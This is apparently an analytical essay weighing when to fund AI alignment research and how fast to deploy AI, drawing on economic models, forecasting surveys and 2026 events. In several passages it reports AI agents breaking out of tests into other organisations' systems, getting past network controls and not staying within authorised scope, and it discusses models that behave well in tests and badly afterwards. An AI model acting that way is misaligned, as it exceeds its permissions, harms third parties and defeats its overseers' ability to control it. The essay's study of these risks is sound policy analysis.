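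The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why keeping a choice open can be worthwhile. Suppose a power company could flood a valley for a dam. There is a 50 per cent chance that the valley is ordinary and the dam makes $60 million, and a 50 per cent chance that the valley contains something valuable and the dam loses $50 million. Building now is worth $5 million on average. But suppose a year-long survey would show which kind of valley it is, and the delay would cost $5 million in lost electricity. The company would then build only if the valley was ordinary, and would make $55 million in that case, so waiting is worth $27.5 million on average. Waiting is better because the company can still build after the survey, whereas it cannot undo the flooding.

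Like building the dam, letting an economy become dependent on AI is hard to reverse, so Arrow and Fisher's argument favours slower deployment. Its implications for research are less clear, because money spent on research can't be recovered either. If that were the only irreversible loss, their reasoning would favour waiting. Whether to fund research now depends on how its cost compares with the harm from being unprepared, and on the chance of a warning.

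### A worked case

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If it is, a research programme costing *c* lowers the chance of a loss *L* by Δ, and otherwise it achieves nothing. Starting now is worth

*p*Δ*L* − *c*

on average. Someone who waits spends nothing until a warning comes. If the danger is real, let *q* be the probability that a usable warning comes in time, and suppose that the programme then works as well as it would have done earlier. Waiting is worth

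*pq*(Δ*L* − *c*),

so acting now is better if

*p*Δ*L*(1 − *q*) > *c*(1 − *pq*).

This example uses illustrative values of *p* = 2 per cent, Δ = 10 percentage points, *L* = $100 trillion and *c* = $50 billion. The loss is equivalent to world output staying 15 per cent down for almost seven years. Acting now is worth $200 billion minus the $50 billion cost, or $150 billion. Waiting is worth about $199 billion times *q*, so acting now is better as long as *q* is below about 75 per cent. If *q* is 50 per cent, acting now is worth about $50 billion more than waiting. If *q* is 90 per cent, it is worth about $29 billion less.

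Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about when to start working on safety, because only one of them expects a clear warning. How much evidence each would need before acting also depends on their other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Acting now is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | 50% |
| The danger has a 0.5% chance of being real | Never better |
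| The loss is $15 trillion | Never better |
| The research costs $5 billion | 98% |
| Early research is half as effective as later research | 25% |
| AI makes later research twice as effective | 38% |
| AI makes later research ten times cheaper | 75% |

The fourth row is a problem for arguments that rest on economic disruption alone. At these odds, a single year like the worst of the Depression would not justify a $50 billion programme. The programme would be justified only if the damage lasted longer or the research cost less.

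In the last row, cheaper research later hardly helps someone who waits, because they pay for it only in the rare case where the danger is real and a warning comes. Better research later helps them much more.

A funder can also spend part of the money now and hold the rest until there is a warning. Suppose the first $5 billion of the $50 billion programme achieves a fifth of its effect, because researchers begin with the most promising ideas. At *q* = 75 per cent, spending that $5 billion now and holding back the other $45 billion is worth about $154 billion, slightly more than spending everything now or spending nothing until a warning. Spending on earlier detection of danger also has value because it raises *q*. In this example, each ten-point rise is worth about $20 billion to someone who has decided to wait.

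### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply reasoning like Arrow and Fisher's to deployment. In their model, every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Their examples of harm include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks that disrupt production. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

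A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain exceeds

*μλη* × (the cost of being stuck).

Here *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the example, these start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, so a sector that switches at once has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of getting stuck. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output and grow as the technology improves. For a sector in the middle of that range, the loss from getting stuck equals 193 years of its current output, so the new technology would have to nearly double output immediately to be worth the risk.

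Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. An initial 20 per cent belief that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years. If the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, then under the formula about 3 per cent of sectors switch within 20 years and 29 per cent within 30, with full adoption after about 40.

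If the technology's growth advantage is 1.8 percentage points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging, and because a few years' delay sacrifices little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too early because other people suffer part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date while other sectors experiment freely. For example, a government could allow AI agents in shops years before it allows them in power grids.

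They describe the paper as a first attempt and urge caution about its conclusions. In the model, society learns about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. If people instead learn mainly by using it, slower adoption also slows learning. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) studied this case and found that it generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small experiments, which can reveal harms while the damage is still limited. He also wants governments to make AI adoption easier to reverse, as a form of insurance.

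Small experiments would reveal some of the dangers described in earlier sections better than others. One hospital could test whether its wards still function with the AI switched off, but a trial at one bank could not show what happens when a thousand funds running the same model all decide to sell.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not include safety research, but they note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse. An effective safeguard would lower the chance of a disaster or of getting stuck with a harmful technology, so people could enjoy the benefits sooner. On this view, early alignment work is partly a way to avoid a 40-year wait for those benefits.

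### How much is it worth spending?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

American officials value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. If *s* is the share of output that goes on reducing the risk, Jones finds that the best choice satisfies

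*s*/(1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of life).

The value of life is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the risk is 1 per cent and spending 1 per cent more lowers it by 0.01 per cent of its current level, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

His full model gives much larger answers. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1 per cent and arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade. This falls to 8.3 per cent if the risk is only 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

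Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of them, it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These figures exclude any concern for future generations. Including a modest concern for them raises the average to 18.4 per cent.

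Jones's calculation assumes a disaster that kills everyone. An economic collapse might kill far fewer people, or hardly any, so most of the value he calculates would disappear. In his baseline, spending a whole year's output lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If the disaster destroyed one year's output and killed no one, that spending would save, on average, only a quarter of 1 per cent of a year's output. His figures therefore can't be used to argue for preventing a depression.

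The worked case above gives a more favourable answer because it assumes that research is much more productive. In that case, $50 billion lowers the overall chance of the loss by 0.2 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same share of world output would lower the risk by less than 0.0002 points, roughly a thousandth as much. Neither figure was measured. The first few billion dollars in a small field probably achieve more than Jones's curve implies, since they pay for the best ideas, but a factor of a thousand is a lot to assume. The economic argument works only if research achieves a lot per dollar, whereas Jones's argument holds even if some of the money is wasted.

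### The case for waiting

Early research may not apply to the systems that are eventually built. In the early 2010s, much of the small alignment field studied idealised agents that pursued an explicit mathematical goal. Companies went on to build systems that learned from huge amounts of human writing, and much of the earlier theory was hard to apply to them. In the worked case, if early research is half as effective as later research, the threshold for *q* falls from 75 to 25 per cent, and waiting becomes the better choice even under quite pessimistic assumptions about warnings.

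But researchers can choose work that is likely to stay useful when the technology changes. The 2017 method, for example, was used first on video games and later on chatbots. Better ways to log what an agent does, revoke its passwords or test whether staff can manage without it should help whatever kind of model runs the agent. Waiting also doesn't produce knowledge, since later researchers can learn from each generation of systems only if somebody studies it.

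Gans stresses that delay also has drawbacks. In the same column, he lists advances in cancer detection, safety systems and tools for disabled people, and argues that a pause should be justified by more than speculative fears. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year, as the IMF estimates, delaying that growth by a year would cost the world about $500 billion a year, or some $5 trillion over a decade. That is a hundred times the cost of the research programme in the worked case. This is a serious objection to a general pause, but a much weaker one to research, which can proceed while people go on using AI.

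A newer argument for waiting is that AI may soon do alignment research better or more cheaply than people can. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic has also been studying automated alignment researchers. If such systems work, a dollar spent in 2028 might achieve what ten dollars achieve today. The table above shows that better research would matter more than lower costs. If AI doubles what later research can achieve, waiting is the better choice whenever *q* is above 38 per cent.

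The evidence that AI can do this kind of work is mixed. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people had made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. By then, people had found most of the easy improvements, and they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

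Alignment is likely to be harder to automate than programming. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. A computer can't check in the same way whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. If a misaligned system did the research, people would also need a way to tell honest results from merely plausible ones. Developing one is itself alignment work, which people would have to finish before they could rely on the automated researchers.

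### What 2026 suggests about warnings

A warning is usable only if somebody notices it, the people in charge act on it, and enough time remains for the research. If the chances of these three conditions are 90, 70 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are met, then *q*, the chance of a usable warning, is about 32 per cent. For *q* to reach 75 per cent, all three chances would have to be about 91 per cent.

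Anthropic's attempt to watch for one danger shows how hard it can be to notice. The company's safety policy defines a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

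In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was low and found that the case, which relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, was inadequately supported. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had still not reached its threshold for this risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Meanwhile, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it already has.

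Anthropic defined the alarm in advance and had skilled people watching for it, but months later experts still disagreed about whether it had gone off. To its credit, Anthropic also invited METR to review and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion, which suggests that outside reviewers could raise *q*.

The main evidence for a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate, as quoted by The Indian Express, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured by a combined benchmark score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration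 to AI assistance.

These findings are less solid than they sound. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence again concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to take Anthropic's word. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

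If progress really is twice as fast, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra reasons that progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each used to contribute half and only software has sped up, software progress must have tripled. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a multiple of about ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model estimate their own gain at around twelve times on average, though people are poor judges of this.

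Faster AI progress leaves less time between a warning and the danger. Suppose that, at the current pace, a warning sign would appear six years before AI could cause a disaster, and the research needed to prevent it would take four years. The researchers would finish two years early. If AI progress were twice as fast, they would have three years and finish a year late, unless AI sped up their work by at least a third. Rodriguez similarly argues that each new model may arrive sooner, leaving less time to test the last one.

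Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability–control gap as the difference between what AI can do and people's ability to govern it. They caution that a widening gap does not prove control is inadequate, because safeguards may have started with a comfortable margin. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer suggest that the margin was already thin for agents testing cyberattacks.

Forecasters did not foresee the acceleration in AI progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. In February, a simple model by Thomas Kwa of METR put the near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. By November,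 Cotra warned that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That extrapolation may well be wrong, since a trend based on one year at one company could easily end. But if informed forecasts can change this much in nine months, it is unwise to plan on several years' notice.

Companies acted on some of the year's warnings. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, after another agent got past its network controls, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, it also shelved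 the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving the release, and did so before the model had harmed the public.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to allowing the evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. METR's findings about Anthropic's pace cover the same months in which Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

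These responses weaken the claim that nobody will act until disaster strikes. But the temporary pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, and the research in these examples takes years. Two weeks is enough time for a company to fix a network filter or rotate its passwords, but not to invent a new method. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on how much research people have done beforehand.

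Anyone who said in 2023 that they would wait for a warning may already have had one in 2026, when agents broke out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. Those incidents are fairly direct evidence that developers cannot yet make agents stay within their instructions, but much weaker evidence that such failures could bring down an economy. A person could reasonably conclude that it is time to work on controlling agents but too early to prepare for the collapse of payment systems across a continent.

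The chance of a timely warning, *q*, also differs between routes to collapse. A slump from lost jobs would probably give the most notice, because firms take time to reorganise and statisticians publish unemployment figures every month. A market crash driven by similar trading models might give a few minutes' notice. For misbehaving agents, where alignment work has most to offer, a *q* above 75 per cent is hard to defend after the 2026 break-in, because some OpenAI staff had seen early signs about seven weeks before the public heard of it.

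## Are the scenarios too speculative to act on?

People who call these scenarios speculative may mean that a scenario with so many steps is unlikely to happen, or that nobody can put a sound probability on it. They may think that businesses adopt new technology slowly, so institutions will have time to adapt. Or they may object to talk of catastrophe because it distracts from harms that AI already causes, or because it makes AI companies look important. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the others.

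### Long chains and vivid stories

If an outcome requires five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. Even at 80 per cent a step, it is only about 33 per cent.

Each step added to a scenario makes it less likely, but people tend to miss this when the steps make a good story. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the combined event was a special case of the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

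Citrini's memo, which commentators blamed for a fall in share prices, is persuasive in the same way. It gives the month of the crash, the unemployment rate and a product manager's old salary. Each detail makes the story more convincing, but also makes it less likely that the whole story will come true. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one researcher similarly said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to discuss, but that this does not show it is the greatest risk.

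The argument for early alignment work doesn't depend on the details of Citrini's scenario. Three of the argument's five premises describe how a disruption would happen: AI comes into wide use, people cannot readily correct some of the systems, and the failures spread. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. The other two are about how much alignment work helps and when, which are matters of degree.

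Multiplying can also make a danger look too small. Suppose that AI progress over the next decade is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, and if it is slow, each has a 20 per cent chance. Averaged over both cases, every step has a 50 per cent chance, so someone who multiplies the averages gets 3 per cent. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 16 per cent,

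about five times as high, because the steps share a cause and tend to happen together.

The forecaster Nate Silver made a mistake of this kind in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best an even chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 per cent. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute that forecast, but a candidate who had survived three stages would have looked much stronger than he did at the start, so Silver should have given him better odds at the remaining stages.

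An early step can also make later ones less likely. An early failure may frighten people into adding safeguards, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

People can partly choose how many steps to divide a scenario into. Few will say that a step is 98 per cent certain, so a critic who uses ten steps, gives each a 90 per cent chance and multiplies them will get 35 per cent, however likely the outcome is. In his report on power-seeking AI, a careful example of this method, Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities of between 40 and 95 per cent and got about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

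A single chain also describes only one route to disaster. If five independent routes each have a 3 per cent chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because different routes need different factors. For example, a criminal can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy. Some steps may happen together, and a route may begin at a later stage.

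Adding routes to collapse strengthens the case for preparing in general more than the case for alignment. For example, a crash caused by trading systems all selling at once counts towards the 14 per cent, but alignment research would do little to prevent it.

### What the surveys measured

There is no long record of AI disasters to count, so researchers ask people to estimate the risks. The best-known survey is by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered. The Forecasting Research Institute questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions. It ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 and published its latest results on catastrophes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

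*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts in this study were asked to assume business as usual.

| Who answered | Event | Typical answer | Would a second Great Depression count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% | No |
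| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | About 2% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) | No |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Yes |
| Expert panel and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | Yes |

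The two older questions would not cover an economic collapse that killed relatively few people. The two newer ones would, but they would also cover much smaller events. An airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005, and the American economy kept growing. A 62 per cent chance of an event at least that bad is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a depression.

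The answers are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. Yet the 2026 panel gave only 62 per cent, even though its event had a lower threshold and 20 more years to happen. If the 18 risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one could be little more than 10 per cent. The true figure must lie between these extremes, since a single cyberattack might count under several of the 24 headings.

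A few high answers can raise the mean a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 of the AI researchers answered the version of the question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. When an audience at Harvard answered a similar question before a talk on the subject, the mean was 50.5 per cent, but people who go to such a talk are probably more worried than most, and the wording differed slightly.

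The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes researchers who gave dates for two similar milestones, AI carrying out most human professions and the full automation of labour. The median dates were more than 69 years apart. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. But even a perfect sample of AI researchers would have no special knowledge of bank runs or power grids.

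The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound foundation. An insurer can price a car policy because it has records of many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so they offer personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

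The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that imprecise and disputed probabilities can still be useful, since people who manage risks routinely work with them and doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was a much better guide. But the engineers knew the shuttle well, and nobody has comparable experience of an economy run by AI.

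Economic collapse is easier to study than extinction in one respect, because large falls in output have happened many times. The economist Robert Barro counted 60 falls of at least 15 per cent in output per person across 35 countries in the twentieth century, or about one per country every 60 years. Most came from the world wars and the Depression. That rate is a starting point for estimating the risk, but how much AI will raise or lower it is still a matter of judgement.

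A decision may not need a precise probability. In the earlier wait-or-act example, the research was worth funding as long as the danger had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. People who put the chance at 3 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent can both support that research. The surveys' vagueness matters more for costly measures, which make sense only if the danger is quite likely.

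### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They argue that new methods, such as a better language model, can appear suddenly, but that companies can be slow to build products with them and people can be slow to use those products. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and changed how they managed them.

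Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to test them on real roads in small steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

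Another of their examples is less reassuring. The medical software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already noticed the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason hospitals will be cautious. Yet hundreds of American hospitals were using the tool before outside researchers exposed its flaws.

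Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the prediction of gradual adoption. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, AI would take another 13 years to reach every firm, although adoption often speeds up before it levels off. Large companies are moving faster. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

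Software development shows how the benefits can get held up. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match. Evidently, something besides writing code was also slowing the programmers down.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology advances quickly. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast is therefore compatible with their view.

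They did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction is already in some doubt. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The test is close but indirect, since most donors would not say they had acted against their own interests.

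Slow average adoption of AI protects well against a slump caused by job losses, because it gives workers and governments time to respond. It protects much less against a failure that spreads through a few important firms. The faulty CrowdStrike update grounded flights even though it crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. If the largest banks all relied on one AI model, they could fail together while most small firms still used no AI.

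Slow adoption also does little to stop attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's economic effects have so far been normal, but he considers its dangers much less normal. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and rely on better defences rather than slow adoption to protect them.

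The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their theory. They write in their guide that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a company's internal tests, so they harmed another organisation without any customer adopting them. Governments and other companies may therefore have fewer chances to intervene than the theory suggests.

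"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that a badly misaligned system would rarely get control of anything important. If someone sends a robot to buy paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, its owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests fits this account well. The argument is weaker for a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. The paper treats such deception as an engineering problem and predicts that AI will help detect it, but the summer's incidents show that a company can overlook warning signs for weeks.

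Scott Alexander and his co-authors dispute much of this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. The disagreement about control matters most to the argument for alignment research, which is a useful extra if ordinary security, limits on access and human approval are enough, but essential if they are not.

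Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience through public reporting of AI failures, early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and help for hospitals and small agencies to find flaws in their own software. These measures would be worthwhile whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because many businesses would then depend on the same models and share the same flaws. In the collapse argument's terms, such a restriction could increase the risk of correlated failure.

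They acknowledge a practical weakness in their case for resilience. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software companies to cooperate for years, and the American government has not been good at organising this. A president can more easily restrict a handful of companies.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that even normal AI will worsen inequality, cost many people in particular occupations their jobs and weaken democracy, and it treats these dangers as far more important than a machine takeover. Someone could accept the paper's whole theory and still worry about severe disruption, but would spend more of the available money on unemployment insurance and backup systems.

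### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. The editors were thinking mainly of extinction, and their argument applies less well to economic collapse. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article from October 2026, treats economic disruption as one of the neglected problems, arguing that a focus on national security distracts from mass unemployment and cyberattacks.

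Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three kinds of rating.

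The headlines about human survival made people more inclined to think that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could easily be chance given the number of effects the researchers tested. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, were more likely than existential ones.

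One result did suggest distraction from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about threats to survival rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same allowance. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people forget about present harms, but much weaker evidence about budgets and laws. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on job losses. The participants also answered soon after reading, so the experiments did not test the effect of years of such coverage. The researchers asked some participants whether they would support a petition or government policies on AI, but the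 article's main text does not report the answers. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

Researchers could test the stronger claim by comparing how many hearings, grants and laws dealt with present harms before and after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023. A single law can address both present harms and more speculative risks. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers software that employers use to select job applicants, and also puts duties on companies whose most powerful models could cause large-scale harm.

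Extinction may be a poor subject for getting the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about it have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as disruption to their jobs. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical experience and an interest in finding messages that work.

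Messer (2026) makes a sharper accusation of self-interest in *The death of humanity*, published in *Fortune*. He claims that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because this makes them important. He points out that American unemployment stayed low through the first three quarters of 2026, despite years of warnings. That is a fair objection to confident predictions of immediate job losses, but low unemployment doesn't show whether AI agents can break into a hospital's systems. Messer also co-founded a company that sells AI to businesses, so by his own standard readers have reason to be suspicious of his reassurance.

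Price recommends setting motives aside unless they affect how credible a warning is. A company's interests can still affect which remedy it proposes. An expensive licence for powerful models might make the public safer, but it would also keep out smaller competitors. Legislators can reduce this problem by preferring measures that would also inconvenience the large companies, such as letting outside inspectors publish their findings.

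### How much evidence precaution needs

Price's rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. How much evidence people need before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Emergency doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court demands much stronger evidence and accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Funding research on a possible danger is more like testing a patient, while banning a product is closer to convicting a defendant.

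A simple calculation shows how much the required probability can vary. If a measure costs *c* and would avert a share *a* of a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above

*c* / (*aL*).

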